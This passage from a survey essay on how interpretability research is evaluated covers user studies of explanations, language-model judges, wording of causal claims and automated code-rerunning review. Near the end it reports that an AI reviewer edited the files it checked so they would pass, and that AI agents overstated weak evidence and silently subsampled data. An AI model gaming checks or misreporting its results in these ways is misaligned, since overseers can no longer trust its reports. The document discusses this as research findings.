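| Decision quality | Makes a decision with the model's help | The model is good and the participant copies it |
| Self-reported trust | Rates their confidence in the model or in their own understanding | The explanation sounds convincing |

For counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim asked participants which change would produce a different output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a slightly different version. The participant sees a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same material, and predicts the model's answer to the second question. The participant then predicts it again, this time with an explanation of the first answer. The improvement between the two rounds measures how much the explanation helped.

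Tests of decision quality need a similar comparison, with a group that gets the model's predictions without the explanations. If people are right 70% of the time on their own and the model is right 90% of the time, anyone who copies the model will also reach 90% without using the explanations. Agreement about concept names, which Guide Labs measured for Steerling-8B, is not on the list because the annotators never had to predict or use anything the model did.

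### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these measures in four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. For all but one apartment, every group saw the same prediction, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

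In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test on twelve more. For each test apartment, people in four of the five groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced both. The stranger one had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to its predicted price.

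People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at predicting their model's output, and people who saw the eight-feature model's weights were worst. But people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. The model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than the participants' own estimates, so following it more closely would have helped them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't.

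The second experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and the main results were the same. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ is their final estimate and *m* is the model's prediction. Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature model influenced people's estimates about equally. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

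Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making an estimate first had drawn their attention back to the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the weights corrected the model less, as before, but among those who were warned, the difference was not significant. This fits the distraction theory, though the experiment did not measure attention directly.

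A person who knows that each bathroom adds $350,000 can predict the model's output, but still has to notice that the rule makes no sense for a one-bedroom apartment. People's success at predicting a model's output therefore isn't evidence that an explanation helps them catch errors. The experiments used only one simple model and one task, so they can't show how often transparency makes people worse at catching errors.

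### Heat maps and prototypes

With images, people also have to work out what the explanation refers to. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on 950 people. Two produced heat maps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, were designed to be interpretable and classified a picture by comparing parts of it with patches from training images. In the main tests the pictures showed birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

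In one task, people judged whether a single prediction was correct. Given heat maps from GradCAM, a popular method, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. In another task, people saw four possible answers, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the right one. With GradCAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier had been right but only 26% when it had been wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Across the studies, participants rated their own understanding at about 3.7 out of 5 and lowered this to 3.5 after learning their scores.

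ProtoTree uses a tree of yes-or-no questions about whether a patch is present. Participants understood how a simple decision tree works (86.5% correct), but picked the right species only 34% of the time, even when the model was right. They couldn't follow the comparison inside each step, as their ratings of how similar two patches looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and didn't show them numbers that prototype models use. The objection weakens the results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree but doesn't explain why people accepted so many wrong predictions when shown heat maps.

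In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 participants study a classifier's predictions with explanations, then predict its output for new images without any, so that the explanations could not give away the answers. One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. After three rounds of training, people who had studied GradCAM maps predicted its output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Some methods also helped, though less, with a classifier of leaves, but none helped with a classifier that often confused two species of fox.

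A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier. These maps didn't help, so the benefit in the husky task didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its result on a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how much the classifier's score falls. More faithful methods were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less so. The researchers suggest that a map can show where the classifier's evidence is without showing what it is. A highlighted ear, for instance, doesn't show whether its shape or its colour matters.

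### Explanations that language models write

A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, which increases the danger that a plausible explanation will mislead people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

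With 700 predictions in each round, that is about 14 more correct answers, which may be noise. Answering the same question a second time might also have helped a little. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but their results are much better evidence that explanations make people feel able to predict. On questions that changed a premise, participants did worse than a coin toss both without the explanation (36%) and with it (40%).

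Some models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influence later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models on simple maths problems and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and people with experience of AI did no better.

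In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model next wrote about what to find first instead of stating the length of a sprint. Such a change may affect the order of the reasoning without affecting the final answer. The study therefore shows that readers misjudge what shapes the next sentence, which is a narrower claim than saying they misjudge why the model reached its answer.

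### Language models as judges

Studies with people are too slow for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, so researchers usually score feature descriptions with language models. Most have one model describe a feature and another use the description to predict where the feature is active, as Heap and colleagues did for random networks. Other versions test the feature's effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), for example, a language model judge picks which of three sets of texts matches a description.

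Judges agree well with people on narrow tasks like these. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the scoring for 30 features, and GPT-5-mini made the same prediction 97.3% of the time. That figure can overstate the judge's accuracy, because if most texts don't activate a feature, two judges who usually answer "no" will usually agree. The correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.74, so almost half of the variation in one is not explained by the other. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with two annotators on 40 features. But switching judge models in that study changed the pass or fail decision for 13% of features on one score and 20% on another.

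Agreement is worse when the judge has to decide whether a feature is valid. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists reviewed the same 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common, so the psychologists rejected 64% of the features the model accepted. They agreed on 70% of the candidates, but about 56% agreement would be expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.31.

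Using language models in place of people in simulation tests is riskier still. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the judges' averages cover explanations from three models, while the people saw only GPT-4's. The weaker judge also started at 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, probably because it could decline to answer and a refusal counted as wrong. Some of its improvement may come from answering more often. On questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

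Whether an explanation helps or harms can depend on the judge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour, using five language models as judges. The explanations helped the weak judges but misled the strong ones, which predicted better without them.

Even perfect agreement with people would show only that a language model can replace a person in the scoring task. The judge in that task receives one description and is told which feature to consider, whereas an engineer with a misbehaving model has to find the relevant feature among thousands and work out what to do about it. Agreement also wouldn't solve the null baseline problem, since random networks get high scores on this task too.

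### Tests with experts

Researchers who build circuits and SAEs can reply that their tools are for specialists, so results from people recruited online don't count against them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' work partly supports this. They designed the odd apartments by looking at the model's weights to see how much it would add for a bathroom. The weights distracted participants but helped the researchers find a flaw, because the researchers were looking for one. Lay participants are the right choice when the tool is meant for them. *PatchLens* (2026), for example, adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, and its developers analysed results from 61 people without a formal background in AI.

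But this reply still calls for tests with experts. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design. Studies with specialists also tend to be small or to have aims other than measuring performance. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring SAE features and tests it on 12 computer science students with experience of language-model research. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured notation, sought out practitioners in interpretability, safety and model development, but for qualitative insight.

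In a fair test, experts would use the new tool for a realistic task whose answer the organisers know, such as finding a planted flaw (as in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit). Some of the models should have no flaw, so that false alarms can be counted. The participants should not have built the tool, and they need time to learn it. For comparison, they should also spend the same number of hours working with the best alternative tools, and with a sham version of the new tool with shuffled feature descriptions. If the sham works as well as the real tool, the descriptions aren't what helped.

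Experts are scarce, but a dozen could be enough for such a study. It would need about 58 audits under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75%. Twelve experts could supply 60 per condition if each audited fifteen flawed models, five under each condition and in random order, plus a few sound ones. The analysis would have to allow for differences in skill between the experts. Each flawed model would also need a different flaw, because an expert who had found a flaw with the tool would know where to look for it without the tool.

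## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

Interpretability researchers use the same few verbs to report very different tests. They write that a model "encodes" a fact, a head "performs" a step or a feature "represents" a concept, whether they trained a probe, ablated a component or read some texts. Readers can't tell from the verb what the researchers did, and may assume they did more. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares papers' wording with their methods, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme for sorting questions by the kind of evidence needed to answer them.

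### Pearl's three levels

Questions about association, the lowest level, are about whether two things occur together in observed data. Questions about intervention, the next level, are about whether changing one thing changes another. Counterfactual questions, the highest level, are about whether the outcome of a single case would have been different if something about the case had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't answer a question at a higher one. For example, asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia data, but giving patients asthma would not have helped them survive.

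Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests. Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *y* the model's behaviour, refusal or compliance. The three claims are then

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

The first claim is that knowing the activations helps to predict refusal. The second is that the model's refusal rate changes when researchers set the activations to a chosen value, which is what *do* means. The third is that the model would have behaved differently on one particular prompt, *x*₀, with the other activations.

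The difference between the last two would matter to a safety team because different changes in individual cases can produce the same average. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests before an edit and 60 after it. The edit may have turned 10 compliant answers into refusals, or it may have turned 30 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers.

Researchers can test what a network would have done on a particular prompt if its raw activations had been different. They run the prompt with and without the edit, keeping any random sampling of words the same. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a network contains no extra randomness, so a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output. In medicine, this kind of comparison is usually impossible because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Joshi and colleagues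 describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain, which is true for counterfactuals about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had taken the user for a child, researchers first have to establish which activations correspond to taking the user for a child.

### One property in three sentences

The same piece of research might lead to any of these sentences about refusal, and each needs different support.

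| Sentence | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The probe decodes refusal" | Accuracy on new prompts that clearly beats controls, such as shuffled labels or a random network | Whether the model uses the information |
| "Changing this direction changes refusal" | An edit along the direction, a random edit of the same size, and a stated set of prompts | Whether the model normally uses this direction, and whether it has other routes to refusal |
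| "This is the circuit for refusal" | Tests that the circuit is enough by itself, that the model needs it, and that no different circuit does as well | Whether the circuit works the same way in other models and on other kinds of prompt |

Even a well-controlled intervention gives little evidence of what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect didn't show what the region contributes. Language models also compensate for damage, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers.

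Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and to predict which later quantities an intervention should change, in what direction, and which should stay the same. Researchers can derive checkable predictions of this kind from "This head copies a signal about harmful words to the end of the prompt", but not from "This head matters for refusal".

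Calling a circuit "the circuit" implies that no other circuit could do the same job. The network that computes XOR twice contains two such circuits, so a researcher who found one could truthfully call it "a circuit" but not "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues count "the circuit" as counterfactual wording, although they write in their appendix that a missing proof of uniqueness is not a mismatch between levels. A circuit could pass every counterfactual test on every prompt even if another circuit could do the same job. It is clearer to treat uniqueness as a separate claim, which needs a search for alternatives.

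### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main methods, not at random. Under human oversight, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims from each paper and gave each claim two levels.

Each claim was given two levels, one for its method and one for its wording. The levels, from lowest to highest, were association, intervention and counterfactual. Among methods, probing counted as association, and ablation, patching and steering counted as intervention. In the wording, "predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method.

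Of the 185 claims that could have a gap, 99 did, or 53.5% (95% interval about 44% to 63%). In 76 of them the gap was one level, typically because a paper described patching results in mechanistic terms. In the other 23 it was two levels, as when a paper claims that a model "encodes" something based on a probe. Claims in abstracts had gaps about as often as claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the wording. The average rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery (64%) and lowest in applied papers (35%).

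These figures depend heavily on who does the coding. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, later classified the same claims from a fixed prompt and found gaps in 34% to 66% of them. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 42% this time. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims, and their overall agreement (0.56) was below the 0.6 standard the researchers had set in advance. When the researchers excused 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the original rate fell to 47%.

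The paper is also inconsistent about its central example. Its audit codebook treats "encodes" as counterfactual, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, so an author who followed the checklist could fail the audit.

That inconsistency supports the researchers' explanation that the gaps come from the lack of a shared vocabulary, since many people write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". The audit measures how strongly a reader could take a sentence, and the researchers ask that nobody cite it as evidence that the audited findings are untrustworthy. One paper, which they discuss anonymously, described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. That wording went beyond the paper's methods, but several groups have since replicated its findings. Loose wording still does harm when somebody outside the field, such as a regulator, acts on the stronger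 reading.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

Researchers were calling for stricter claims before the audit. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argued that attention heat maps and pictures of a network's components help researchers form ideas about a model, but often don't lead to predictions that an experiment could contradict. Morcos had seen an appealing idea fail in 2018, when he and others found that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much a network needs it.

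In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the model itself, not the larger system around it. It must refer to things that really exist in the model, not merely give people a useful picture of it. It must trace a chain of causes from input to output, and it must be falsifiable. By this definition, a successful probe is a clue but not yet a mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't trace a chain of causes. A companion paper adds virtues such as simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings, which can help researchers choose between explanations that have survived testing.

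*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* asks for two further properties, reproducibility and predictive power, and uses a translation example to show why refutability isn't enough. Suppose a neuron makes a model choose the masculine form for "doctor" in Spanish, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron may detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it may detect men, in which case the masculine form is correct. Both explanations are refutable and fit data like the training data. But they make different predictions about a female doctor, so a researcher who commits to one has to say how the neuron will respond in that case.

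### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should follow a convention from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to state the assumptions under which the data single out that cause. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: the chosen components include every causal route, the patch doesn't open a normally dormant route, and the score captures the behaviour in question. A good faithfulness score doesn't test these assumptions. For example, Makelov and colleagues built a small network in which a patch worked perfectly through a dormant unit.

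The proposed rule has five parts. Authors should say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

To show the need for the rule, one person coded ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as enough support for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but this adds almost no evidence because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the body of each paper. In this larger audit, 19 to 26 of the 30 abstracts used a score in place of an argument, depending on how strictly the coders'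 disagreements are resolved.

Some of the coding also seems harsh. Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit gets no credit for a test that could have refuted its claim. Yet they ran a completeness test, which the circuit failed. That test checked one of Lin and Liu's assumptions, although Wang and colleagues didn't call it an assumption.

Lin and Liu say their rule imposes no particular theory of causes, which is their answer to the objection that it is premature. They accept that the sections it calls for could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests. They illustrate the rule by applying it to an old paper, but offer no trial showing that it improves new ones.

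### Registered predictions

Two other proposals do include trials. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism and register it before they generate the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls, and finally check whether the claim also holds under different conditions, without readjusting anything.

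Bugaud tried this on one mechanism in small recurrent networks, in which certain dimensions of the network's state don't depend on the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the method's positive predictions were right, and it found 92% of the true cases. Breaking the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

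The most persuasive result is that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds set in advance. This shows that the procedure can reject hypotheses, and without registration a researcher could have moved a threshold to save a favourite. But the trial was easier than a similar test on language models would be. Few teams could train 300 language models to test a prediction, and a mechanism in a small recurrent network is easier to define precisely than "refusal".

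Researchers can register a claim about a large model in advance when the claim is about that one model and the new data are prompts. Mahale saved an analysis plan and thresholds before measuring how often analysts' circuits disagree. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) adds that a small pilot can predict the resources needed to test a claim about a mechanism, so researchers could register a budget along with the claim, as they do for clinical trials.

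### Review by rerunning the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that reads a project's report and runs its code. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a second run gives the same numbers, and whether the finding carries over to a new model or new data. The paper tests the reviewer on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people.

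More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. Many of these failures were mundane, such as missing packages, and don't mean a conclusion was false. Others were serious. One agent wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent computed a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so.

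The AI reviewer agreed with human judges on over 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 faults that people had found and reported 51 more. When it could not run code, its agreement fell to about 45%. However, the judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project.

The 51 extra faults also need outside confirmation. The reviewer ran three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any run. If each run wrongly flagged 5% of sound items, three independent runs would together flag about 14%. The judges rated the quality of the reviewer's reports highly, but they rated only one of the runs. In early versions, the reviewer sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

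Rerunning code is a good way to catch wrong numbers and missing experiments, but it can't show whether mean ablation was the right choice for the question. Code that works perfectly can still measure the wrong thing, so this kind of review complements the rules about wording and assumptions.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and software would trace which assumptions each claim depends on and add a warning to the claim if any of them were refuted. Their motivating case is two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed. Lan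 and colleagues say the platform depends on active users, whom they have yet to recruit, so nobody knows whether it would work.

### The case for exploration

A drawback of rules like these is that researchers need a hypothesis before they can register a prediction, and they get hypotheses by exploring without one. For example, nobody could have registered a prediction about S-inhibition heads before someone had noticed heads that behave that way.

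A reviewer who insisted on completeness would have rejected the indirect-object circuit, and the field might have lost a useful result. The circuit gave other researchers something specific to study, and many later tests of circuits and patching started from it.

Brain research developed in a similar way, according to Hu and colleagues. Early reports of single cells that respond to faces didn't explain how the brain recognises a face, but they led to more precise questions about what groups of cells represent and how other regions use that information. Hu and colleagues present their principles as questions to return to as the evidence changes, rather than as a fixed checklist.

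Strict rules would also be hard to apply. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable, so a journal that required completeness would have no standard way to measure it. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from working freely at first, but they think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to begin setting minimal standards.

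The opposite risk is that researchers call a finding tentative in an exploratory paper and a later paper cites it as established. The random-network and dead-salmon results show how easily a search without safeguards turns up something that looks meaningful. Researchers can still explore, as long as readers can tell that the work is exploratory.

### What a proof of concept should report

A proof of concept doesn't need a representative sample, several models or a study with users, and its authors may choose the most favourable example they can find. They still have to give readers enough information to judge that one case and to avoid reading more into it:

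- **The exact case.** This means the model, the behaviour and the prompts. *FlyHack* (2026), which tests claims about an artificial model of a fly's visual system, found that the circuits meeting its criterion changed with the way it represented a circuit and with the trained copy it examined. It recommends stating both, along with the model family and the intervention.
- **How many cases the researchers tried.** One success in three attempts and one in three hundred prove the same thing about existence, but they lead to very different expectations about the next case. Anthropic's report of how often its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight is useful for this reason.
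- **The choices in the analysis.** Readers need to know the metric and the type of ablation, and whether the researchers settled on them before or after seeing the results.
- **A null baseline.** The same procedure should go through a random network, a nonsense task or a random edit, whichever fits the claim.
- **What the explanation leaves out.** This includes the unexplained share of the behaviour and the worst failures, not just the average.
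- **A result that would refute the claim,** and whether anybody has looked for it.
- **Working code and data,** since a claim about one case is worth little if nobody else can examine that case.

Most of the matching takes only a few sentences, because the researchers already have the information. For example, the details Gao and colleagues disclosed would support this wording: "In one weight-sparse transformer trained on Python, 12 nodes close strings almost perfectly when mean ablation removes the others. We chose this circuit from among those for 20 tasks because it seemed simple. Our circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing." This is more careful than announcing that they had found the circuit for closing strings.
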